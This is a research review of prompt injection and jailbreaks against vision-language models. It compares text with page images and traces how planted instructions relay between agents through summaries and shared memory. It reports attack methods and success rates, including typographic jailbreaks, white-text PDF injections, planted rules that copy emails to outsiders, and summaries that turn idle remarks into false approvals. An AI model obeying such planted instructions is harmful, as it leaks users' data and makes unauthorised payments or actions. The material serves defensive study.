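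The gap between text and images also varied by model when Zhang and colleagues trained a program to write the last few words of an injection, separately for text and for images. The injections succeeded 93% of the time as text and 56% as images against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 87% and 1% against GPT-5.4 mini.

The attack on the OpenClaw agent worked on GPT-5.5 only with an image. This does not contradict these results, because the same instruction was not tested both as text and as an image.

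### Harmful requests as text and as images

Many studies of text in images use jailbreaks instead of planted instructions. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco call their tests typographic prompt injection, but they are jailbreaks by the definitions used here, because the pictures contained harmful requests and the user's message told the model to follow the picture.

The researchers chose 1,000 requests from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests wrapped in known jailbreak techniques. They gave each request to four models as text and as images of black lettering on a white square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the lettering in 12 sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. The three commercial models ran with their external safety filters off. GPT-4o judged the responses and counted an attack as successful if the response contained any information that could help with the harmful aim, even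 with a warning.

| Model | Text | Image, most successful size | Image, 6-pixel type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

Images were much less effective than text at getting past the safety training of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two were equally effective on Qwen, and text was modestly more effective on Mistral.

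More than half of GPT-4o's gap comes from requests that used GCG, a method that adds a computed string of characters to a request to stop the model from refusing. These requests made up about 23% of the collection and succeeded on GPT-4o 76% of the time as text and 5% as images. Turning the string into pixels may have destroyed the exact tokens it depended on, but this cannot be true of every model, because the same requests worked equally well in both forms on Qwen.

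#### Type size and similarity

The success rate rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels, then levelled off. Balakrishnan and colleagues place the threshold at about 8 to 10 pixels, where the models begin to read the lettering reliably.

They also looked for a way to predict which images would work without querying the target. They used two embedding models, which convert text and images into vectors that can be compared, and measured the distance between each request and its picture:

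d = ‖ v_image / ‖v_image‖ − v_text / ‖v_text‖ ‖

Here v_image and v_text are the vectors for the picture and the typed request. Dividing each vector by its length ensures that only its direction affects d. A smaller d means the embedding model represents the picture and the text more similarly.

Across the 12 type sizes, smaller distances went with higher success rates on all four target models. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Blurring, rotating or otherwise degrading the images produced a similar pattern.

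The embedding distance between a request and its picture probably measures little more than legibility. With one embedding model, the distance fell from 1.19 at 10 pixels to 1.09 at 28 pixels, but the success rate of attacks on Claude also fell, from 21.6% to 18.0%, instead of rising. The distance also failed to predict which kinds of jailbreak would work better. GPTFuzz requests were closest to their pictures but never worked as images on GPT-4o, while TAP requests were further from theirs and worked 38% of the time.

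A follow-up experiment in Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* blog series distinguished attacks that failed because the model couldn't read the image from those it refused. The researchers took 50 requests that had worked as text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded images. With 6-pixel type, 35 of GPT-4o's failures were reading problems and 10 were refusals. The researchers then added a perturbation to each image that brought its vector closer to the text's vector. Reading problems fell to 10, but refusals rose to 28, and only one attack succeeded.

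Claude at first gave an empty response to 39 of the 50 heavily blurred pictures. After the change, it gave an empty response to 14, and 28% of the attacks succeeded. A low success rate with tiny or blurred lettering is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist the same words if it could read them.

#### Studies in which images did better

Other jailbreak studies support the expectation that images are more dangerous. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, moved entire harmful requests into images and tested them on three open models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. The success rate was on average 7 percentage points higher than with four other ways of presenting the request, three of which also used pictures. It was 11.6 points higher than with plain text alone.

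Safety instructions may also work less well on images. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, gave LLaVA-CoT, an open model that writes out its reasoning, a reminder to refuse harmful content. The reminder cut the success rate of harmful requests from 55.6% to zero when they were text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when they were in an image. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model does not use its multimodal reasoning mode without an image.

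The results for more capable models are mixed. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a request encoded as symbols with a key succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% of cases as pictures, compared with 11% for a similar code in text. But when the request had to be worked out from riddles, text succeeded more often than pictures on all five models tested with both, including Claude (40% against 14%). Some of the picture riddles failed because the models misunderstood them.

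*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) found almost no difference between images and text on two newer models. Human raters judged the responses to 726 prompts, half of which included images. The prompts succeeded 27% of the time with images and 26% with text on GPT-5, and 19% and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cisco's test had found a gap of 25 percentage points on the same Claude model. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, and Ford and colleagues often paired a picture with typed text instead of writing the whole request in the picture. A gap measured with one set of prompts therefore cannot be treated as a fixed property of the model.

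Putting harmful text in an image does not by itself stop models from refusing it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that they refused 61% to 100% of harmful text in images when the accompanying question was neutral.

### Refusing and obeying

Zhang and colleagues explain how images can help a jailbreak but hinder an injection. Refusing harmful content and following an instruction are different behaviours, and both may be weaker when the words are in an image. A simple model makes this clearer:

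P( success ) = F × (1 − R)

F is the probability that the model treats the words as an instruction to carry out, and R is the probability that it then refuses because of the instruction's content.

Moving an instruction from text to an image can raise the success rate of one attack and lower that of another, as some invented numbers show. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to act on the picture, so F is high in either form. Suppose it is 100%, and that putting the request in an image lowers R from 60% to 45%. The success rate then rises from 40% to 55%. An injected instruction to report a different bank account contains nothing obviously harmful, so R is close to zero and the success rate is roughly equal to F. If the image lowers F from 70% to 10%, the success rate falls by about the same amount.

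Cisco's results for GPT-4o and Claude do not fit the simplest version of this account, in which images weaken refusal and the user's request keeps F high. In a blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues attribute the low image success rates to strong safety filtering. Another possibility is that the models were less likely to act on words in a picture, even when the user told them to. The success rates do not show which explanation is right, because a refusal and a harmless description of the picture both count as failed attacks.

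Some injections involve both behaviours. For example, a planted instruction to reveal a patient's medical record comes from someone with no authority and asks for something a model might refuse to do even for its own user. Putting the instruction in an image could make the model less likely to follow it but also less likely to refuse it, so only a test on the particular model can show which effect is larger.

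### Believing what a page says

A model can also accept a false statement that contains no instruction. Lee and colleagues tested this on 13 models with passages that contradicted an answer the model had given consistently from memory. They presented each passage as text or as an image of that text, and counted how often the model adopted the passage's answer in all three attempts.

On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the contradicting answer 2.5 times as often from images as from text, and GPT-5.4 did so 1.4 times as often. On another set, the ratios were about 1.6 and 1.1. Most of the open models showed smaller differences, and the two LLaVA models adopted the contradicting answer more often from text. When a model received two conflicting passages, one as text and one as an image, the order often determined which one it followed. On one set of questions, eight of the 13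 models switched their overall preference when the order changed.

Turning a document into page images may therefore make a model less likely to obey a command in it but more likely to accept a false claim. The experiment used facts for which the models already had answers, but an assistant usually has no earlier answer to compare with the bank account number on a supplier's invoice. A false number printed as an ordinary payment detail could mislead the assistant as text or as an image, because there is no instruction to resist.

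## Why does a model read an instruction on a page and not follow it?

A model that ignores a command in a page image may have failed to read it. The six models that Liu and colleagues tested could answer ordinary questions from page images, but that does not prove they read the one line the attacker added. The researchers checked by asking three of the models about that line.

### Reading, understanding and obeying

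The researchers measured reporting, understanding and execution on about 90 documents. To measure reporting, they asked the model to copy out the planted passage word for word without acting on it, and counted a failure if it obeyed the command instead. To measure understanding, they asked the model to pick which of four operations the passage requested and give the exact marker or phrase. To measure execution, they asked the document's ordinary question, as in a real attack, and checked whether the model carried out the command.

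| Model and command | Reported, image | Understood, image | Executed, image | Executed, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91% | 91% | 38% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 98% | 93% | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 96% | 99% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 52% | 64% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54% | 55% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 37% | 86% | 2% | 30% |
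| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 67% | 7% | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72% | 24% | 2% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 76% | 49% | 77% | 97% |

Gemini could copy out and identify nearly every command in an image. It identified 99% of the replacement commands and obeyed none of them.

GPT-5-nano read the images less well, which probably explains some of its failures but cannot explain all of them. It could copy out 52% of the append commands. If it had obeyed those as readily as it obeyed the same commands in text, it would have added the marker in about 43% of cases, but it never did.

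A low score for understanding can mean that Qwen read a command and obeyed it instead of copying it. Qwen reported only 2% of append commands and 1% of replacement commands from text because it tended to obey commands it was asked to copy, as it did in 89 of its 90 responses in the replacement test. Of the commands Qwen copied correctly from images, it obeyed none of the append commands and 4% of the format commands.

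Liu and colleagues also rewrote the commands as neutral descriptions that still contained the marker. Qwen then stopped appending the marker or putting it in the answer's format, with both text and images. In the earlier successes, Qwen was therefore following a command, not just repeating an odd string it had read.

To test reading, Zhang and colleagues had a larger group of ten models transcribe pages of tool output. Every model got at least 97% of the words right. Accuracy was lower for strings such as account numbers and web addresses, falling to about 93% for the two weakest models, which often miscounted zeros or repeated digits in long numbers.

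Such mistakes don't explain the gap, though. In one test, the researchers counted any call to the attacker's chosen tool as a success, even if the details were wrong. GPT-5.4 mini made such a call in 75% of cases when the document was text and in none when it was an image, although it had transcribed 99.5% of words correctly in the reading test.

### The same page as an OCR transcript

Liu and colleagues ran an OCR program on the page images and gave Qwen the resulting transcripts as text. This let them compare three forms of the same 89 documents, with commands to append a marker or change the answer's format:

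| Form of the document | Commands executed |
|---|---|
| Original text | 71% |
| OCR transcript, with errors | 42% |
| Page image | 1% |

Qwen followed instructions in the OCR transcripts far more often than those on the original pages, even though the transcripts contained misread characters. Garbled text is evidently not enough to make it ignore a command. The comparison is imperfect because an OCR program and Qwen's vision encoder may misread different things.

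The researchers then corrected the OCR errors inside the planted command. Exact copies of the marker rose by 14 percentage points, but execution rose by only 3, too little to distinguish from chance. So the misspellings mainly kept the model from copying the marker exactly, and most of the drop from 71% to 42% remains unexplained. OCR can also lose line breaks and spacing, which may have made the command less prominent.

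Running OCR on an invoice can therefore restore much of the effect that a planted instruction loses when an assistant reads it as an image. An agent that transcribes a page for another agent may also restore some of that effect.

### What the user permits

A model that can read a command on a page may ignore it because nobody with authority has told it to comply. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the page the same and varying the user's typed message, which either prohibited or permitted the operation the document requested. Neither message specified the operation, so the model still had to get that from the page.

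When Gemini was allowed to follow embedded instructions, it carried out the append and format commands in 100% of cases, from both images and text. It had carried out few of the commands in images when following them was forbidden. The lettering was the same both times, so illegibility cannot have caused those refusals. In the formula from the last section, permission raised F, the probability that the model treats the words as an instruction to carry out.

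Permission also made Qwen much more likely to follow commands in images. Permission made little difference for text, because Qwen obeyed nearly every text command even when the user had prohibited it. With permission, GPT-5-nano obeyed nearly every text command but still followed commands in images far less often, which fits its weaker reading scores.

An office worker who tells an assistant to follow any instructions in an attached form gives it much the same permission. The assistant may then follow a planted instruction that it would otherwise have ignored.

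### Copying a command's internal state

The experiments so far compare inputs and outputs. Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could also change the model's internal computation. At every layer, a language model has a vector, called a hidden state, for each position in its input. Activation patching copies some of these vectors from one run of the model into another. If the answer changes accordingly, the copied vectors carried information that influences the answer.

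The researchers paired a document containing a command with a version containing only the neutral description. They recorded the hidden states at the positions of the planted passage in both runs and calculated the difference:

δ = h_command − h_neutral

They added δ to the neutral run at the same positions, near the start of the sixth or twelfth of Qwen's 36 layers, and let the model answer. The input contained no command, but the model sometimes appended the marker, changed the format or replaced its answer, depending on which command δ came from. Adding a random vector of the same size, or adding δ at other positions, had no such effect.

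This also worked with page images, but the effect was weaker. Replacement was the easiest operation to induce from an image and appending was the hardest, the same order as in the ordinary attacks. So a command in an image produces a state inside Qwen that can trigger the operation.

Subtracting δ from runs that did contain a command stopped all three operations. This is weaker evidence than making the model carry out a command that isn't there, which only the right state can do. Many kinds of damage can make a fragile attack fail, and a random disturbance of the same size also stopped most of the image attacks.

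A second patching experiment found a difference between text and images. Each document contained two random codes, and the command named one of them for the model to use. A simple classifier identified the named code from the hidden states at the command's positions in 100% of text runs and 98% of image runs. The researchers then replaced those states with states from a run in which the command named the other code.

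With text, the answers switched to the new code. In one test of the append command, 55% of answers contained the new code and none contained the old one. With images, 59% of answers to the format command still contained the old code and none contained the new one. The classifier could find the code at the command's positions in the image, but the model evidently got it from somewhere else.

### Where an image command goes

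To find out where, Liu and colleagues used attention blocking. Attention is the step in each layer where the vector for one position draws on the vectors for others. They prevented every position outside the command from drawing on the positions inside it, in all 36 layers. They used 48 documents, with a user message that prohibited the operation, and counted only exact copies of the code.

| Blocked positions | Text, append | Text, format | Image, append | Image, format |
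|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 83% | 53% | 79% |
| An equal number elsewhere | 94% | 86% | 49% | 80% |
| The command | 0% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| The whole page with the command | – | – | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for text were inevitable, because words in a text document can influence the answer only through attention, and the researchers had blocked that route in every layer. Surprisingly, the same block hardly affected commands in images.

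The vision encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so the vectors for an apparently blank margin can already contain traces of a sentence printed elsewhere on the page. Blocking the sentence's own positions in the language model does not remove these traces.

Liu and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the block in place and replacing the vectors for the rest of the page. Qwen stopped executing the command when the replacement vectors came from a clean page. When they came from a page whose command named the other code, Qwen gave exactly the answers it had given for that page under the same block. The pixels outside the command were identical on all these pages, so the vision encoder must have spread the command, including the code, into the vectors for the rest of the page.

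A defence that removes a suspicious region after the vision encoder has run could therefore leave a working command behind. Blurring the text before the encoder runs, as the filter for smart glasses did, avoids that problem.

However, the spreading doesn't explain why image commands usually fail, since a command that reaches more of the page might just as well be stronger. The blocking test also used image commands that succeeded more than half the time without a block, so it mainly shows how image commands work when they succeed.

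### How far the findings from Qwen apply

In text-only models, too, recognising an attack is separate from obeying it. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took runs in which a model had obeyed an attack and replaced the vector at the last position before its answer with the average vector from runs in which it had resisted.

In Qwen3-4B, a classifier could detect an attack with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer onward. But patching had little effect before layer 19 of 36. At layer 24, it made the model resist the attack in about 90% of cases. Liu and colleagues had found effects much earlier because they patched the command itself. A command's content can be present at its own positions long before it affects the position where the answer begins.

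Most of these attacks were in the user's message. When Wen and colleagues put instructions in retrieved documents, patching made the model resist in 43% of cases, but a random vector did equally well. Their main result is therefore better evidence about attacks typed by the user than about instructions in a document such as an invoice.

None of the patching or blocking results come from Gemini, GPT or Claude, since these methods require access to a model's weights. Gemini and GPT-5-nano also read commands that they didn't follow, but the cause could be different. Even public models with similar designs can use images differently. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL adds visual vectors to the language model's input and again at its first three layers, a design adapted from the earlier model DeepStack.

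Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, supplied the input and later layers of vision-language models with two versions of a photograph that differed in the colour of one object. When they changed the colour only at the input, Qwen3-VL-8B changed about 65% of its answers about that object. Changing it only at the later layers had no effect. DeepStack changed 5% of its answers in the first case and 63% in the second. Although the test concerned colours rather than commands, it is a reason not to assume that another company's model handles a planted sentence as Qwen does.

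### What training teaches a model to obey

Images can strongly influence a model in other ways. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* that the emotional tone of a picture affected the safety of eight models' answers more than the tone of the user's words did. The weakness of image commands therefore needs an explanation specific to commands, which Zhang and colleagues look for in how models are trained.

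Developers first train a base model to continue text and, if it is multimodal, to process images. They then train it on examples of requests and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. If the gap arises because these requests are mostly typed, it should be wider in tuned models than in base models.

Zhang and colleagues compared four open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They planted tool-call commands in documents and counted how often each model made the call.

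| Model | Text, base → tuned | Image, base → tuned | Gap in percentage points, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% | 9.5 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% | 2.4 → 64.2 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3 → 90.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% | 47.6 → 52.3 |

The gap grew in all four models, and greatly in two. But the largest model already had a gap of 48 percentage points before instruction tuning, so tuning cannot be the only cause. All the rates are multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 trials per figure, and the small changes in the last row could easily be chance. The two versions of each model also differ in everything else the developer did after the base stage, so Zhang and colleagues treat the comparison as correlational evidence that tuning widens the gap.

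In another experiment, they changed the training directly. They took 12,379 harmless requests from a public collection, turned each into a picture of its text, and paired it with a good written answer. They then trained three open models (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen-3.5-4B and Qwen3-Omni-30B) on these pairs, which contained no attacks, for fewer than 200 steps.

Afterwards, the success rate of injections in images was 13 to 19 percentage points higher on all three models. The researchers had left the vision encoder and the projection unchanged, so the language model received the same vectors as before but used them differently.

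This is stronger evidence than the comparison of base and tuned models, but it lacks two controls. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a matching set of models on the same requests written as text, and didn't test the trained models on text injections. The training may have made the models more obedient in general without narrowing the gap between text and images.

In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) moved ordinary questions about pictures into the pictures themselves. On one set of questions, the open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 61% when the question was typed and 0.4% when it was in the picture. The researchers then trained a model of similar design on 846,000 examples with the instruction in the picture, alongside ordinary examples. It scored 59% when the question was typed and 55% when it was in the picture.

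The training closed most of the gap without making the model much worse at typed questions. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to read printed text better, since LLaVA-1.5 often garbled its meaning when asked to repeat it.

The same researchers found that a typed hint could partly replace training. Qwen-VL-Chat, another open model of the time, scored almost zero on these questions without a hint and 31% when they added a typed request to answer the question in the image. Permission from the user had a similar effect on the newer models.

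A page's appearance may also affect whether a model follows an instruction on it. Zhang and colleagues found that, on three models, injections succeeded 6 to 8 percentage points less often when the same text appeared in a mock page of search results than when it appeared in plain black lettering on white. They suggest that a familiar layout may encourage a model to treat the words as content. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking partly by style, although those experiments used only text.

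### Models that operate screens

Many agents now work by looking at screenshots and clicking. Zhang and colleagues expect that training for this work could teach a model, perhaps incidentally, to act on words in images, and so reduce the gap. They infer this from their fine-tuning experiment, which used pictures of written requests and no screenshots of software.

Qwen3-VL is a partial counterexample. Its developers trained it on large amounts of data about operating desktop, phone and web interfaces, yet Qwen3-VL-8B follows append and format commands much less often from images than from text. This is not true of replacement commands. One possible reason for the gap is that the user's request in such data is usually typed, so the model learns to use the screen to carry out that request, not to take requests from the screen. The developers also describe a later training stage that used only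 text.

Tests of screen agents do not answer this question. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five general-purpose models as phone agents and found all of them vulnerable to text planted on the screen, but it excluded models specialised for operating screens. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) covers 19 models, including such specialists, but its attack uses harmless-looking icons and buttons, rather than instructions, to make the agent click in the wrong place.

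VentureBeat reported in 2026 that prompt injection failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The tasks differed in more than the form of the input, so the screen may not be the cause of the higher success rate.

For the later Opus 5, Anthropic reported large gains in resistance to injection across coding, computer use and browser use, and The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. A model can therefore learn to operate a browser without becoming easy to control through injected instructions. None of these studies tested one model before and after screen training with the same instruction as text and as an image. Such a test would make it clearer whether that training narrows the gap.

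## What happens when an agent passes a poisoned document to another company's model?

A company might split its invoice work between two agents. The first reads each invoice and writes a note in a shared memory, and the second reads the notes and makes the payments. The agents may run on models from different companies, perhaps because one model is cheaper and the other handles payments more reliably. The payment agent never opens the invoice, so a sentence planted in an invoice can reach it only through the first agent's note.

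When an agent reads a poisoned document and passes on its output, the injection can reach a second agent through that output. This is called a relay. It differs from transfer, where the second model receives the attacker's injection directly. In a relay, the first agent may have left the instruction out, copied it, reworded it or already obeyed it.

If the first agent forwards the original file and the second opens it, the second faces the injection directly, as in transfer. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) covers a related case in which a perturbed picture spreads through 128 agents. They all run on the same open multimodal model, so a picture that works on one is likely to work on the next. A written note can work across different models, because any language model can read it.

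### Following one document with a canary

Checking only the final payment cannot show which agent stopped an attack, so Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique token, called a canary, in each injection to trace its path. Each canary was a fixed word followed by eight random hexadecimal characters. Those characters have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations, so a match is almost certainly not a coincidence.

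In the document test, agent A uses a tool to extract the text of a PDF, then writes a summary to shared memory. Agent B reads the summary and sends a report. A program records every tool call and result, and checks for the canary at four stages.

| Stage | Where the canary appears | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | In the result of a tool | Agent A has received the planted text |
| Persisted | In what agent A writes to memory | The summary contains the canary |
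| Relayed | In what agent B reads from memory | The canary has reached the second agent |
| Executed | In the arguments of an outgoing tool call | Agent B has put the canary in a report |

The chance that an attack gets through the whole chain is a product:

P( executed ) = P( exposed ) × P( persisted | exposed ) × P( relayed | persisted ) × P( executed | relayed )

The vertical bar means "given that". If any of the four factors is zero, the attack never succeeds. If agent B never sends the canary, it may have resisted the instruction or never received it, and the success rate for the whole chain doesn't show which.

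### Results with web pages

Wang first ran the chain with planted text on a web page. There were five models, and the results list one model per chain.

| Model | Canary in the summary | Canary in an outgoing call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

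Every model received the planted text, and the models' results diverged when agent A wrote its summary. Once a canary was in memory, it always reached an outgoing call. No canary survived in the 40 summaries by Claude models, although with so few runs the true survival rate could be as high as about 9%.

Wang concludes that a Claude model in the first position protects any agent after it. This must be true for the canary, since agent B cannot send a token it never received. But the runs don't establish that the same model would clean every document, because they all used one kind of task and openly worded instructions.

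In a related test with a single agent, GPT-4o-mini sent the requested report to the user's supervisor, then sent a second report containing the canary to the attacker. A user who checked only that the first report had arrived would not notice the second.

### Results with PDFs and audio

A later version of the paper adds 138 runs with the same model in both roles and 48 with models from different families. The PDFs carried the instruction as visible text, as one-point white text, or in the metadata. Other trials used audio transcripts.

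The next table gives the results for pairs of the same model without any defence. Each cell represents three runs.

| Model in both roles | Variant | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | Visible | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | White text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Visible | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | White text | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
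| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Visible | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | White text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Visible | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini is missing from the table because it never called the tool for extracting PDF text in any of its 18 runs. It therefore never opened a PDF, and its rate of zero does not measure its resistance. Wang could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the tool's format was incompatible with it.

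The white text did slightly better than the visible text on GPT-4o-mini. Wang suggests that this was because the extraction program put the white text first, ahead of the paper's abstract. But the difference is a single run, and better evidence suggests that instructions are less effective at the start. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same instruction at the start, middle or end of the material an agent read. In tasks with tools, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 40% of cases when it was at the start and 51% when it was at the end.

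The paper gives no separate results for metadata. It reports, without figures, that injections in audio transcripts had no effect and that the models treated the spoken instructions as narration.

For the mixed families, the paper prints results for 12 of the 48 runs, all with visible text:

| Agent A, which writes the summary | Agent B, which reads it | Canary in the summary | Canary in agent B's report |
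|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An injection can pass from one company's model to another's. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summary, the canary disappeared, as it had with web pages. When the same model read a summary by GPT-4o-mini, it put the canary in its report in two of three runs. Wang offers a hypothesis for larger studies to test, that Claude filters planted instructions when it writes but not when it reads.

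### Why writing and reading might differ

A model can leave an instruction out of a summary because it is irrelevant to the user's request, without recognising it as an attack. An instruction to email a stranger, for example, has little to do with the contents of a research paper. Guo and colleagues found that when an injection fails, the model has usually ignored the instruction rather than openly refused it. Among failed attacks where GPT-4o had read the injection, it ignored the instruction in 81% and openly refused it in under 1%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 67% and refused it in 33%.

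Model families may also differ in what they do after resisting. According to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude tended to ignore an injected instruction without comment and finish the user's task, while GPT tended to follow it or abandon the task. An agent that silently ignores the injection would produce the clean summaries that Wang observed.

Agent B reads a note that another agent wrote, and nothing in the note shows that one sentence came from a stranger's PDF. Schwarz calls this problem "trust inheritance", meaning that one component accepts another's output without checking it independently.

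*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how this can defeat a system whose agents are each well protected. CaMeL is a defence in which an agent settles its plan from the user's request before it handles untrusted data. Three agents with this protection worked together on a user's request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address.

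The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their original plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as the trusted part of its input, so it made its plan from text that included the attacker's instruction. The attacker thus changed what the system did without any agent breaking its own rules.

Models may also comply more readily with other agents than with documents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models from mid-2025. Three of them refused a harmful instruction in a retrieved document but carried it out when another agent, running on the same model, asked them to. The test favoured the attacker, since a model counted as vulnerable if one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. The agent receiving the request was also set up only to do what the other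 agent asked, so it had little reason to question the request.

#### A summary can add authority

When an agent summarises a remark, it can make the remark sound more official than it was. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied the notes that agents write for themselves when a long task no longer fits in their input. The software deletes most of the history, and the agent continues from its own summary. The study involved no attacker, and the same model usually wrote and read the notes.

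Summaries sometimes said that an action had approval when the task's records showed that it did not. In one case, a manager had approved a name change and then withdrawn the approval. The summary mentioned only the approval, and the agent made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the agent did not make the change in any run.

Chu traced 42 false approvals of this kind. In 21 of them, someone with no power to approve anything had made a comment, such as that a certain type of change needed no approval, and the summary recorded it as permission. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding a sentence to an invoice saying that the finance department has already cleared the payment.

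Such errors were rare without an attacker. Two AI readers confirmed false approvals in 0.1% of one open model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. But when Chu replaced the false sentences, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 repeated runs, and from 17 to 11 in 48 runs in a later set.

### Evidence against a simple rule

Wang's own web and memory trials contradict the idea that Claude Haiku 4.5 filters instructions only when writing. In one trial, Wang planted the injection in memory beforehand and asked a single agent to read the notes, summarise them and email the summary. Haiku followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs, whereas a model that filtered only when writing should have obeyed it.

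Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 of 20 and 2 of 3. If Haiku were equally vulnerable in both tests and failed in two of the 23 runs, the probability that both failures would be in the group of three is about 1% (3 of the 253 possible pairs of runs). Something about the relay probably mattered, but reading from memory can't by itself explain the difference, because it was common to both tests.

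DeepSeek shows the same pattern more strongly. It followed none of 24 instructions planted in memory, but all eight that it read on a web page or in a database. Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored memories than to fresh tool results. A general tendency to discount memory cannot explain both this result and the two-agent chain, where agent B also read the instruction from memory and the canary reached an outgoing call every time.

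Several differences between the tests could explain the different results. In the chain, agent A had rewritten the instruction, perhaps in a form that fitted agent B's task better. Agent B also received a finished summary and may simply have forwarded it with the canary included, whereas the agent with the planted memory had to summarise long notes before sending anything.

A run counts as executed if the canary appears anywhere in an outgoing call, even if the report goes to the right person. An agent would therefore count as obeying an attacker if it copied the summary into an ordinary report or quoted the canary while warning about it. Wang inspected 22 successful runs from the earlier text trials and found no refusals that quoted the canary, but did not report the same check for the PDF runs. Haiku's two failures could therefore be less serious than they look.

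#### What the agent has to do

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran a larger test of whether agents store and obey planted instructions, with 410 runs across 29 models or model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The planted document contained a fake company rule requiring a copy of every outgoing email to be sent to an outside address. An agent read it in one session and could save it to memory. The software then deleted the conversation, and three sessions later a user asked the agent to check the stored rules and draft an email.

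Most of the Google and OpenAI models that stored the rule also followed it. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store it, which fits Wang's results. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits them less well, because Leong treats it as a model that stored the rule without acting on it. Here the user had asked the agent to find and save compliance rules, so saving one more was part of the work, whereas Wang's user wanted a summary of a document. A model that drops an irrelevant instruction from a summary may keep one that looks like what the user asked for.

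Leong's results for reading also depended on the task. When the user asked for a draft, three models never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each. They hardly sent any emails at all, though. Leong then supplied the text and asked them to send it:

| Model | Leak when asked for a draft | Leak when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
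| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

An agent that appears to resist a stored instruction may simply not have had an occasion to carry it out. In the invoice system, the note could remain in memory and have no effect until someone asks the second agent to make a payment.

Leong also tried pairs in which one model wrote to memory and another read from it, but all the models were OpenAI's. A fault in the memory tool affected those runs, and Leong does not treat them as proof that an instruction can pass between models.

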